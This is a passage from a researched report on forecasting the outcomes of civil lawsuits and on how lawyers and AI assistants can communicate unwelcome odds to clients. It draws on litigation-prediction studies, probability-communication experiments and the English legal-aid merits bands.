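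Plaintiffs as a group gained from going to trial. Combining the average awards and offers in the study's three categories gives a gain of about $420,000 per case over the last offer, before plaintiffs' own costs. Very large awards account for most of this. In the cases where defendants made the error, the mean award was $1.9 million, compared with a mean offer of $222,000. The data come from a publication to which lawyers report their results voluntarily, so big wins may be more common in the sample than in reality.

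A plaintiff who went to trial would probably have done better to accept the offer, even though the average trial result was much better than the average offer. An investor who funds hundreds of claims can rely on that average, but the 61% figure is a more useful warning for a worker with rent to pay and only one claim, who usually can't.

Some lawyers don't accept that these decisions were errors. Trueman, writing more than ten years after the study, reports that a number of lawyers who made "bad" decisions by its financial test would try the same cases again. But Kiser and his co-authors cite earlier interviews with 735 lawyers, only three of whom said their case had gone to trial because of a desire for vindication. Clients may care more about it. If Dana wants a public finding that her employer treated her unfairly, a settlement offer with a confidentiality clause is worth less to her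 than its amount.

The error rate depended more on the type of case, and on whether a judge, jury or arbitrator decided it, than on the lawyer's experience. Plaintiffs received money in 63% of contract cases, 51% of employment cases and 20% of medical malpractice cases. In the malpractice cases, 81% of plaintiffs did no better than the last offer. Knowing only the type of claim would have been a useful start for a forecast.

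### Forecasting from the court file

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that starts with that kind of information and adds much more. Their sample contains 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 states. The cases began between 1996 and 2022 and produced 835,190 filings and orders. For each document, the model estimates the chances that the plaintiff will win, lose or settle.

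A language model first reads each document, answers fixed questions about it and writes a short summary. The questions cover matters such as the area of law, the parties, the money claimed and the status of any motions. The system then converts the summary and the full text into lists of numbers, which are similar for documents with similar facts or arguments. It uses these to find the 10, 50 and 1,000 earlier cases most like the current one and calculates how often the plaintiffs won. It adds the records of the judge and the law firms in similar cases. A separate statistical method, trained on past outcomes, turns all this into three probabilities. Because the language model doesn't make the forecasts itself, its ability to do so would need a separate test.

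Many earlier systems had an unfair advantage because they used information from the final judgment, such as the court's findings of fact. Lera and his co-authors removed the document that recorded each case's outcome and everything else filed on or after its date. They compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. They trained the model on the oldest 80% of cases and tested it on the newest 20%, to imitate using it to predict new cases at the time.

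The model's most likely outcome was correct for 61% of the test documents. Always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been correct for 45%. Long cases count for more in both figures because they contain more documents. Forecasts for the Supreme Court can be more accurate. The model in *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) predicted 82% of one term's cases correctly, compared with 76% for the leading crowd of human forecasters. But that court has only nine judges, and forecasters have years of their votes to study. Ordinary lawsuits come before many more judges, and most of these suits never reach a judgment.

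The model was much more accurate when its forecasts were close to certain. When it gave a plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was correct 97% of the time, and when it gave more than a 90% chance of a loss, 95% of the time. Together these forecasts covered about one document in twenty. For probabilities in the middle of the range, the model was right only about half the time.

These results aren't directly comparable to the 70% success rate of the most confident lawyers because the tasks were different. The lawyers had chosen cases they expected to take to trial, while court files include many claims that nobody seriously contests, and the outcome is easy to predict when a defendant never responds. Still, the comparison supports the conclusion that a model can reserve its highest probabilities for cases where they are justified, which the lawyers failed to do.

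Many private settlements appear in court records only as dismissals, so Lera and colleagues had to count those cases as losses for the plaintiff. They recorded settlements in 34% of cases, whereas an earlier study of two federal districts estimated that about two-thirds settled. Some plaintiffs in the "loss" group must therefore have received money, and an assistant would be wrong to report the model's 95% forecast of a loss as "you will almost certainly get nothing".

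### More filings, same uncertainty

Lera and his co-authors tested whether a case becomes easier to predict as the defendant answers the claim, both sides produce evidence and the judge rules on motions. They measured how widely each forecast spread its probability over the three outcomes. Their measure, entropy, is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of about 0.80.

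Average entropy rose from 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest. This was a selection effect, because easy cases tend to end early and the late documents come mostly from hard ones. Among cases with the same final number of documents, the average stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. The long cases were hard to predict from their first filing, and later filings did not, on average, make the forecasts more certain.

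This finding also casts some doubt on how well the 481 lawyers did. Goodman-Delahunty and her co-authors dropped 331 cases because the trial date moved past the end of their study. If delayed cases are harder to predict, the lawyers' calibration may have been worse than it looked.

A worker who puts off deciding on an offer because "things will be clearer in six months" may pay six months of legal fees and learn nothing more about the likely outcome. Large changes in individual cases may not show up in an average, though, and one ruling may decide a case. The finding also applies only to the public record, and the parties learn things that never reach the court file.

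### The objection that every case is different

A lawyer or a hopeful client may object that averages are no use in predicting an individual case. Dana's employer skipped the disciplinary meeting and her manager sent a strange email, and data on other people's claims include neither fact. The objection is partly right about the broadest figures. In the American data, 22% of cases ended in a recorded win for the plaintiff, but nobody should tell a particular plaintiff that she has a 22% chance of winning.

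But the outcomes of similar past cases were the best guide to individual ones. The model's five most influential inputs were all win rates among the earlier cases most similar to the one being predicted. The identities of the judge and the law firms added little to the other inputs. Lawyers also judge a new claim by the cases they have seen, even if they insist that every case is different. The model uses tens of thousands of cases, including the kind that went badly and that lawyers may forget.

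The model also offers a practical way to handle the problem in Dana's first table, where the group most like her contained only four people. It uses both the 10 closest cases, which may be very similar but give an unreliable rate, and the 1,000 closest, which are less similar but give a steadier rate, so it doesn't have to rely on a single reference class. It learns from the training data how much weight to give each.

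A simpler version of the model, which used only basic facts such as the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, was correct for 58% of documents. Adding the text, the similar cases, the judges and the law firms raised this to only 61%. The win rates of similar cases can be the strongest single signal and still add little to the model's accuracy, because they probably overlap a lot with the basic facts.

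The extra information helped most where the outcome was fairly clear. In the clearest group of cases, the two versions rarely disagreed, and when they did, the one with the extra information was right 90% of the time. In the hardest group, they disagreed on 45% of documents, and the one without it was right slightly more often. So the objection holds for many cases, in which the winner can't be predicted from either the averages or the details on file.

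Unusual facts can hurt a claim as easily as help it, so they are a reason for caution, though people usually say "my case is different" to explain why their chances are better than the base rate. The 481 lawyers knew the particulars of their cases as well as anyone, and this knowledge had some predictive value, since the confident ones did succeed more often. But they let it move their estimates too far from the average. An assistant should let the details change its estimate, but it should go above 90% only when there is something close to a formal admission of fault.

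### One side of the story

A user's description of a dispute provides much less information for a forecast than a court file does. The file contains the worker's claim, the employer's reply, the judge's rulings so far and references to the evidence. Dana can report that there was no meeting, but she may not know that her manager kept notes of three earlier warnings, or she may think the warnings were too unfair to mention. The students in the motorcycle experiment reached very different conclusions even though they read identical evidence, and a user also chooses which evidence the assistant sees.

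The first document in a lawsuit is also one-sided, since it is normally the plaintiff's own account, yet the model's forecasts became no more certain on average after the other side had responded. This suggests that a good description of a claim, with the type of dispute, the parties and the sum at stake, might give an assistant a fair amount of what it needs to estimate the chances of winning. But the plaintiffs in the study had already decided to sue, often with a lawyer's help, so the study doesn't cover the many people who ask an assistant about their chances and never file a claim.

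In other ways a user can give an assistant more information than any court file contains. Lera and his co-authors note that the public record leaves out things such as the parties' private assessments, their negotiations and evidence that nobody files. Dana knows whether her employer has made an offer and for how much. She may also have the email. An assistant should ask about these things, and about the reason her employer gave for dismissing her, before it offers any number.

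The model forecasts whether a case will end in a win, a loss or a settlement, but not the amount. A correctly predicted settlement could be for $500 or $500,000. The model's forecasts were least certain for business, intellectual property and property disputes, and for cases involving companies. The researchers can't tell how much of the remaining uncertainty comes from law that supports more than one answer and how much from facts missing from the file. A stronger model might extract more from the same documents, so 61% is best read as a minimum for what is possible.

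It isn't safe to assume that the model would be as accurate in another legal system. When the researchers trained it on some states and tested it on others, it was correct for 54% of documents instead of 61%, even though those states share a federal legal system and run lawsuits in broadly similar ways. A British employment tribunal has different procedures, remedies and rules about who pays the lawyers, so a forecast for Dana would need to be based on British tribunal claims, with a record of how each one ended, including the settlements.

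## Experiments on how people take in unwelcome odds

Suppose an assistant had those tribunal records and concluded that Dana's claim would probably fail. The forecast would help her little if she misunderstood it or didn't believe it. Psychologists have studied both problems, but mostly with illness, climate change and official statistics rather than lawsuits, so applying their results to Dana takes some care.

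### What "unlikely" means to a reader

A cautious adviser might tell Dana that she is "unlikely" to win. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives such words official definitions. In its 2007 report, "likely" meant a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences taken or adapted from the report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open a table of the definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

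A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Access to the table helped only slightly. Printing the official range next to the word helped more, cutting the share of estimates outside that range from 53% to 41% and the median for "very unlikely" to 17%.

Readers' mistakes tended towards the middle of the scale. Budescu (2016), summarising a later international study, reports that readers in every sample placed the IPCC's probability terms much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. This makes serious risks look milder in a climate report and bad odds look better in legal advice, where an adviser who writes "very unlikely" to mean 10% may leave the client thinking the chance is one in three. The pattern can be explained without wishful thinking, since the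 differences between readers in the 2009 experiment had no consistent connection with their attitudes to climate change.

Many organisations have drawn up lists that define words for probability, as the legal aid rules in England and Wales do for lawyers' estimates of success. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) notes that these lists vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them. A list also doesn't help a client who has never seen it. An assistant that uses a word for a probability should therefore always put the number beside it.

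### Percentages and counts

Readers also have trouble when they must combine several percentages. In a well-known problem, 1% of women who attend routine screening at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 7.8%, but in an early study 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%.

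The same facts are much easier to use as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer. These counts are called natural frequencies, and they already reflect how rare cancer is, so the reader doesn't have to remember it.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 Austrian students 15 Bayesian reasoning problems, each once with percentages and once with counts, in sessions a week apart. They accepted an answer only if the number was right and the student's written work showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the standard problems with percentages and 46% with counts. On a simpler version, they solved 28% with percentages and 50% with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later found that physicians also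 got 46% right with counts.

In a later meta-analysis of two decades of these experiments, McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found less impressive results, averaging 24% correct answers with counts and 4% with percentages. Counts help a great deal, but most people still get the answer wrong, so an assistant should do the calculation itself and use the counts to show where the result came from.

Dana could easily run into the legal version of this problem. Suppose she reads that 80% of workers who win have emails supporting their story. She has such emails, so she concludes that her chance of winning is 80%. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 200 succeed. Emails support 160 of the winners and 320 of the 800 losers, so only 160 of the 480 workers with emails won, or one in three. Some of the Austrian students made the same mistake as Dana. In the standard percentage problems, 15% of answers repeated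 the equivalent of the 80% figure, compared with 8% when the students had counts.

This evidence shows that counts help people combine several pieces of information. It doesn't show that "20 out of 100" is clearer than "20%" when the assistant has only one figure to give, though it is often cited as if it did. Another advantage of counts is that they can show readers how many cases the figure is based on and what kind of cases they were.

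### Ranges and trust

An adviser may worry that admitting uncertainty will make clients trust the advice less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another saw the figure with a range, and a third saw it with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

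On a seven-point scale, trust in the figure averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between no mention and the range was small enough to be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell a little with the sentence but not with the range.

In a pooled analysis of four of the experiments, giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number (by 0.15 standard deviations) and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The verbal warning reduced trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for the source. The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than readers who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted it and the statisticians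 just as much.

In the third experiment, readers' trust fell when the range appeared alone, but not when it came with a central figure. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make readers more aware of the uncertainty, so a forecast of "an estimated 35% chance" does little to warn them of it.

The main doubt about applying this to Dana is that the experiments concerned facts about the present or recent past, not forecasts, and the readers had no personal stake in the answer. The width of her range is less of a concern. The tribunal figures support a range of 25% to 60% for unfair dismissal hearings, and the third experiment used a proportionally wider one, from 17,000 to 215,000 around a figure of 116,000.

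### Whether people discount bad news

Someone might understand their odds and still decide that they apply to other people. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people to estimate their chances of experiencing 80 misfortunes, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the average risk for someone like them, and after finishing the list they estimated every risk again. An average cancer risk of 30% was good news for someone who had guessed 40% and bad news for someone who had guessed 10%.

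Fifteen of the 19 participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. When the average differed from a person's guess by ten percentage points, the guess moved by roughly seven points if the news was good and three if it was bad. Participants remembered both kinds of news equally well, so forgetting does not explain the difference. If Dana reacted the same way, her estimate of the chance of winning would fall from 80% to only about 65% when she heard that the base rate was 35%. A more pessimistic colleague who started at 10% would rise to about 28%.

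Shah and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that this pattern is a statistical artefact. One of their objections is that the experiments can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a careful woman thinks that 40% of people like her will be robbed at some point but that her own risk is only 10%. She then learns that the average is 30%. This is classed as bad news because 30% is higher than her estimate of her own risk, but the average is lower than she thought, so she has no reason to raise that estimate. Shah and colleagues also showed by simulation that perfectly rational people could produce the apparent bias, and they ran five experiments that found no evidence of optimistic updating.

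Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that two earlier studies had asked people about both the average risk and their own. Few answers in those studies needed reclassifying, and the bias remained. They also dispute the simulation, in which 93% of the simulated people were assumed to rate their own risk below the average. The mean ratio of people's estimates of their own risk to their estimates of the average risk was 0.70 in the simulation but 1.12 in one of the two studies. The 1.12 is not reliably different from 1, and they argue that rational people would show no bias in either direction when the ratio is close to 1.

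Garrett and Sharot also object to the choice of events. Most of the events in some of Shah and colleagues' experiments were rare, which leaves far more room to guess too high than too low, and larger errors lead to larger corrections. When Garrett and Sharot simulated random guesses about those events, a "bias" appeared in all 1,000 runs, in opposite directions for pleasant and unpleasant events. Using everyday events with a more even spread of probabilities, they found that people did respond more to good news, whether the events were pleasant or unpleasant.

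Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) reopened the dispute with *Optimism where there is none*, which found the same lopsided pattern with neutral events, about which nobody has any reason to be optimistic. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tested 100 new participants on events such as buying laundry detergent and did not find the pattern. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Optimism where there is none*, lists this as the only replication attempt and as a failure, but Garrett and Sharot are on one side of the dispute.

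Other studies have mixed results. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, 27 people revised their beliefs less after bad news than after good news, even though a rational person with the same beliefs would have made larger revisions after bad news. In the first study in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 43% of people responded more to good news and 48% responded more to bad news. Mood may also matter. The students in *Negative Mood and Optimism Bias* favoured good news in a neutral mood but not when the researchers had made them sad, and a person who has just lost a job is probably more like the sad students.

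Having money at stake doesn't seem to be enough to make people treat welcome and unwelcome evidence differently. Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, told people the starting odds of two possible situations, one of which would pay them more, and then gave them a series of partly reliable clues. They responded about equally to welcome and unwelcome clues, and on average they came close to the mathematically correct answer. This is encouraging for an assistant that explains the odds on an investment its user did not choose. Dana's claim also reflects partly on whether she was a good employee, and a trader's results reflect on the trader's skill, so both may find bad odds harder to accept than Barron's participants did, but studies of beliefs about oneself have given mixed results.

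An assistant should not exaggerate bad odds on the theory that users will discount them. The evidence that people generally discount bad news is too weak to justify it. If the assistant told Dana 10% when its estimate was 25%, and she took the figure at face value, she might give up a claim worth bringing. It would do better to ask her what she thinks her chances are before giving the base rate, and then discuss why the two differ.

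### What cancer patients know and want to know

Patients often misunderstand the unwelcome odds their doctors give them. Weeks and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, surveyed 1,193 American patients who had received chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can prolong life at that stage but is very unlikely to cure the disease. In the survey, 69% of lung cancer patients and 81% of colorectal cancer patients gave answers that did not show they understood this. Patients who rated their doctor's communication highly were more likely to be mistaken, so a company that judges an AI assistant by how much users like its answers may overlook similar misunderstandings.

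Telling patients their prognosis does not appear to do the harm that doctors fear. Enzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Outcomes of Prognostic Disclosure*, studied 590 patients with advanced cancer, half of whom died within about five months. Although 71% wanted to know their life expectancy, only 18% remembered a doctor telling them. Among patients willing to estimate how long they had left, those who remembered being told gave a median of 12 months, compared with 48 months for the others. Those who remembered were still too hopeful, but much less so. They were no sadder or more anxious once the researchers adjusted for other differences, and their relationships with their doctors were no worse. The study can't prove that disclosure is harmless, because doctors may have spoken frankly to the patients they thought could cope.

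Nearly three in ten of those patients did not say that they wanted an estimate, which is a good reason to ask before giving one. In SPIKES, a widely taught method for breaking bad news, the doctor finds out what the patient already understands and how much they want to know before discussing the results. The method is based more on clinical experience than on trials. For an assistant, most of its value probably lies in asking what the user already understands, because someone who types "Will I win?" has already asked for the odds. She has not necessarily asked how likely her employer is to go bankrupt before paying her, so it makes sense to check briefly whether she wants to hear about that too.

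The case for candour is stronger for Dana than for a patient, because a low chance of winning gives her a reason to settle or to save her legal fees, while a low chance of recovery may leave a patient with few options. If she says she would rather not hear a number, the assistant can respect that, but it should tell her that the number matters before she pays a lawyer or rejects an offer. However, a doctor can watch how a patient reacts and return to the subject next week, while an assistant may have only one reply in which to get this right.

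### How users read an AI's confidence

People judge an assistant's reliability partly from how it writes. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these judgments with the model's internal probability for each answer, which users don't normally see. People overestimated how often the model was right, and their judgments distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones less well than the internal probabilities did.

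Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, users' judgments improved on both counts. The questions had known answers, so the study doesn't show that a model has a reliable internal probability for the result of a lawsuit. But the effect of length should worry anyone designing a legal assistant, because six paragraphs of accurate employment law could make Dana more confident in a forecast that has very little support.

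Hedging in words can also help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), people answered medical questions with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the system opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Users need to lose some trust in an assistant that may be wrong, but a loss of trust was treated as a drawback in the unemployment experiments because the official figures deserved to be trusted.

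Forecasts can also confuse people because they involve two kinds of confidence, one in the outcome and one in the estimate itself. An assistant that gives a claim a 20% chance may be very sure of that figure because it found many similar cases, or it may be guessing. If it writes "I'm fairly confident in this assessment", a hopeful user could easily think it means the claim will win.

### One forecast in four forms

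Suppose Dana's employer did keep notes of earlier warnings, and the assistant finds 60 past claims with similar facts, 12 of which succeeded at a hearing (these figures are invented). The assistant could express this result in four ways.

| Form | What Dana reads | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "You are unlikely to win at a hearing." | Poor on its own, because readers differ widely and drift towards 50% |
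| Percentage | "You have a 20% chance of winning at a hearing." | Better than a word, and easy to compare with an offer |
| Natural frequency | "Of 60 similar claims that reached a hearing, 12 succeeded and 48 failed." | Clearly better for combining several facts; less certain for a single figure |
| Range | "Your chance is about 20%, and probably between 12% and 32%." | Little or no loss of trust, though mostly tested on facts rather than forecasts |

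If she reads "unlikely" as 33%, as the typical reader of the climate sentences did, and multiplies that by the mean award of £13,749, she will value her claim at about £4,500 before costs. At 20%, the claim is worth about £2,750, so she might turn down an offer of £3,500 that she should have accepted.

Words, counts and percentages work well together, even in a short answer: "You're unlikely to win at a hearing. I found 60 similar claims that reached a hearing, and 12 of them (20%) succeeded. With so few cases, the real figure could be from about 12% to 32%." The word "unlikely" gives the user the gist, and the count shows where the percentage comes from.

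### The charge of false precision

Many lawyers would object to giving Dana any percentage. They would argue that nobody can measure the chance that one particular claim will succeed, and that because "20%" sounds like a measurement, she may rely on it more than she should. They would say "unlikely" better reflects how little anyone knows. The IPCC chose words partly for this reason, since many of its uncertainties are hard to measure and its experts don't always agree. Budescu and his co-authors proposed printing numbers beside the words in every sentence, and Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that two Indian experts who helped write the panel's reports disagreed.

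But a vague word doesn't prevent false precision. The client has to decide whether to accept £3,500, so she will turn "unlikely" into some sort of number, and the experiments show that it may be far from the one the adviser had in mind. The adviser will never find out, because both of them think they have understood each other. Budescu and colleagues recommend matching the precision of a statement to that of the evidence, so that one "likely" could carry a range of 66–85% and another 80–90%. Their readers gave narrower estimates when they were shown narrower ranges.

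The objection is more persuasive against badly chosen ranges. The 12% to 32% in Dana's example covers only the luck of having just 60 cases. It assumes those were the right cases to count, but her first table showed that two sensible groups could give 35% and 70%. A range that ignores this can look careful and still be much too narrow. Readers may not notice. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range without explaining it, people did not see the figure as noticeably more or less certain.

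An assistant should explain in words why a range is so wide. If it has only the national figures and no cases like Dana's, it could tell her that between 25% and 60% of unfair dismissal claims probably succeed at a hearing, that the official statistics no longer include the exact rate, and that it can't yet say where in that range her claim belongs. Answering "42%" would be false precision, as would any other figure the assistant produced without data because the user pressed for one.

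Poorly defined events cause some of the vagueness that people blame on numbers. Budescu and colleagues advise writers to define the event before giving its probability, since readers who disagree about a sentence may be disagreeing about what would make it true. "A 20% chance of winning" is much less precise than it looks if Dana thinks winning includes a settlement and the assistant means a judgment in her favour.

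## The legal-aid merits test and lawyers' duties when they state prospects

The civil legal aid rules for England and Wales avoid this confusion by defining success before anyone estimates its chances. Legal aid pays for lawyers for people who can't afford them. Before approving funding for most court cases, the Director of Legal Aid Casework must classify the applicant's prospects of success. *The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) Regulations 2013* define these prospects as the chance of a "successful outcome" at a trial or other final hearing, meaning the outcome a reasonable person would be trying to achieve in the circumstances. The Director must ignore the possibility of a settlement.

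Legal aid doesn't normally cover unfair dismissal, so the merits test wouldn't help Dana. But the test attaches percentages to the phrases lawyers use to describe a case's prospects, and people gain or lose funding because of those percentages.

### What "good prospects" means

The table gives the bands in the February 2024 text of the regulations. The last column applies the general rules to a claim that is mainly for money, has no wider public interest and would cost £10,000 to run.

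| Label | Chance of success | Damages needed for funding |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 80% or more | Over £10,000 |
| Good | 60% to just under 80% | £20,000 |
| Moderate | 50% to just under 60% | £40,000 |
| Marginal | 45% to just under 50% | No funding |
| Poor | Under 45% | No funding |
| Borderline | Disputes prevent an estimate | No funding |

The rules require a better average return from weaker claims. For the same costs, a £10,000 claim at the bottom of the "very good" band returns £8,000 on average, while a £40,000 claim at the bottom of the "moderate" band returns £20,000. A person paying for their only claim might also insist on a better average return if the claim were weaker. The Ministry of Justice's *The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) (Amendment) Regulations 2016* (2016), an impact assessment, explains that taxpayers should not fund cases that a reasonable person paying privately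 would not pursue.

Small changes in an estimate can therefore decide whether a case goes ahead. Suppose two people each have a £50,000 claim that would cost £10,000 to pursue. The one with a 52% chance has "moderate" prospects and passes both the odds test and the costs test. The one with a 48% chance has "marginal" prospects and gets no legal aid unless the case has significant wider public interest. An exception for cases of "overwhelming importance to the individual" covers life, liberty, physical safety and the immediate risk of homelessness, but not claims mainly for money.

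Under *The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) (Amendment) Regulations 2016*, marginal prospects are enough to pass the odds test in some kinds of case, with no further condition. For example, a tenant fighting a possession order or a person seeking protection from domestic violence would pass with a 48% chance of success but fail with a 44% chance.

No lawyer can reliably tell 48% from 52%. Even with a perfect reference class, it would take about 2,400 past cases to measure a success rate near 50% to within two percentage points. If the estimates are right, 48 out of every 100 people refused legal aid because their chances were estimated at 48% would have won at trial, so a refusal on these grounds doesn't mean that a claim is hopeless.

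The percentages covered by each label have also changed. When the government amended the rules in 2015, *Amendments to the Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) Regulations 2013* defined "poor" as 20% to just under 50%, so a 48% case was "poor" until July 2016, when it became "marginal". A 30% case has been "poor" under both versions, but in 2015 it could get funding if a refusal would breach the applicant's human rights, because the High Court had ruled the general 50% requirement unlawful. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in May 2016. A client told only that her prospects are "poor" can't tell whether her lawyer means 10% or 44%.

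### Two ways of not knowing

"Borderline" describes the state of the evidence, not a chance of about 50%. A case is borderline if a dispute about the law, the facts or expert opinion makes it impossible to decide that the chance of success is at least 50% or to class it as marginal or poor. If Dana's claim depended on a conversation nobody else heard, and she and her manager gave opposite accounts of it, her case might be borderline.

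Under the regulations, a case is "unclear" when identifiable investigations should make a reliable estimate possible. Legal aid can sometimes pay for those investigations before anyone decides whether to fund the trial. Dana's case would be unclear if her personnel file might contain warnings she had never seen.

An assistant could borrow both ideas to tell Dana more than "it's hard to say." It could say "I can't estimate this until you've seen your personnel file," which gives her something to do, or "This depends on which of you the judge believes," which tells her that more research may not help.

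### Checking the estimates

Checking whether the bands are accurate would mean collecting every case labelled "moderate" and seeing whether between 50% and 60% of them succeeded. This is difficult because the bands are defined by the chance of success at trial. A case that settles doesn't show whether the estimate was right, and many of the applicants whom the agency refused will never have had a hearing.

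After the High Court's ruling, the Legal Aid Agency funded cases that it rated borderline or gave a 20% to 49% chance of success. In its 2016 assessment, the ministry used eight months of data on these cases to estimate costs, but did not report how many succeeded. Some had probably not finished. The agency also lacked the data to estimate accurately how many cases would count as marginal or borderline and meet the new conditions, so the ministry relied on caseworkers' experience. It assumed that 80% of the family cases in this group would still qualify, along with 25% of the immigration cases and 20% of the rest.

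The ministry also said it could not accurately predict how much more the agency would have to pay winning opponents. If the agency had known its estimates were well calibrated, it could at least have assumed that 50 to 55 of every 100 marginal cases taken to trial would lose.

A threshold also gives lawyers a reason to round up their estimates. The lawyer who prepares an application usually supplies much of the information behind the estimate and earns fees if the agency approves it. The ministry expected its 2016 change to produce about 70 extra grants a year and £250,000 in fees for legal aid providers. A lawyer who privately puts the chance of success at 48% can write 52% without feeling dishonest, because the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish them. If this happens often, estimates should cluster just above 50%, and those cases should win less than half the time.

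Lawyers may overestimate a case's prospects even without the incentive of a funding threshold. The American plaintiffs' lawyers in the 481-case survey had no such threshold to clear and overestimated their chances by about 13 percentage points. An English lawyer who made the same error would put the chance of success at 55% when it was really 42%, which the merits test classes as "poor". A company that earned a fee for each client its AI assistant sent to a law firm would have a similar incentive to let the assistant overstate prospects.

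### What lawyers must tell a client

Lawyers' general conduct rules don't require them to state a client's prospects as a percentage. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules that states adopt, often with changes. Rule 1.4(b) requires a lawyer to explain a matter as far as reasonably necessary for the client to make informed decisions, and comment 5 adds that in litigation the lawyer should explain the prospects of success. Rule 2.1 requires independent judgment and candid advice. Under its first comment, lawyers shouldn't hold back candid advice because the client won't like it.

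In England and Wales, paragraph 1.4 of the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code for individual solicitors forbids misleading clients, including by omission. Paragraph 8.6 requires solicitors to give clients information in a way they can understand and to ensure they can make informed decisions about their options. The Bar Standards Board's handbook forbids barristers from knowingly or recklessly misleading anyone (rule C9.1) and from misleading clients about the services on offer (rule C19). Its guidance on Core Duty 7, which requires competent work and service, includes advising clients in terms they can understand.

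A lawyer who hides a bad estimate breaches these duties, and one who gives an 80% chance without reading the papers probably does too, but one who is sincerely too hopeful does not. The duties also allow vague language. A solicitor could put 55% on a funding application and write "reasonable prospects" in the letter to the client, even though the client has to decide whether to accept an offer. People interpret such phrases differently, so a solicitor who takes paragraph 8.6 seriously should put the number in both.

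### Past results and present odds

The rules on advertising past results differ from those on advising a client about one claim. ABA Model Rule 7.1 forbids false or misleading communications about a lawyer or the lawyer's services. Under comment 3, even a truthful report of past results may mislead if it gives a reasonable person an unjustified expectation that other clients could get the same results, without reference to the facts and law of each case. A suitable disclaimer may prevent this. Commentary published by Kansas Courts is stricter, stating that a ban on creating "unjustified expectations" would ordinarily rule out advertising the size of an award or a lawyer's record of favourable verdicts. In England and Wales, paragraph 8.8 of the solicitors' code requires publicity to be accurate and not misleading.

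An invented example shows why even true statements can be a concern under the rules. A firm hears from 200 dismissed workers and takes on the 50 with the best cases. It settles 35 and wins eight of the 15 that go to a hearing, then advertises an 86% success rate. The figure is correct because 43 of its 50 clients received something. But the firm won only 53% of its hearings, and only about 22% of the people who contacted it got any money through it. A worker reading the advertisement doesn't know whether the firm would take her case.

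Once the same firm has accepted a client, its record is useful evidence for advising her. The firm can tell her how cases like hers ended and how hers differs, which is the explanation that Rule 1.4 requires. An assistant that quotes a base rate without saying whose cases it describes can create the same unjustified expectation, even though it usually isn't advertising for clients.

### How far the rules reach an assistant

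Lawyers who use AI remain bound by all of these duties. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, issued in July 2024, advises lawyers to consult the client when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision, for example when a lawyer uses AI to evaluate the likely outcome of litigation. It also warns lawyers not to hand their professional judgment over to the tool. If Dana's solicitor worked under these rules and got a 20% forecast from a model, he would have to judge whether it was sound and tell her that he had relied on it.

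Bar associations are still adding to this guidance. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. The document has separate guidelines on reliability and "consequential uses", on checking AI-assisted work, and on disclosure and consent. Dent reports in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* that California has updated its guidance and consulted on changing the conduct rules.

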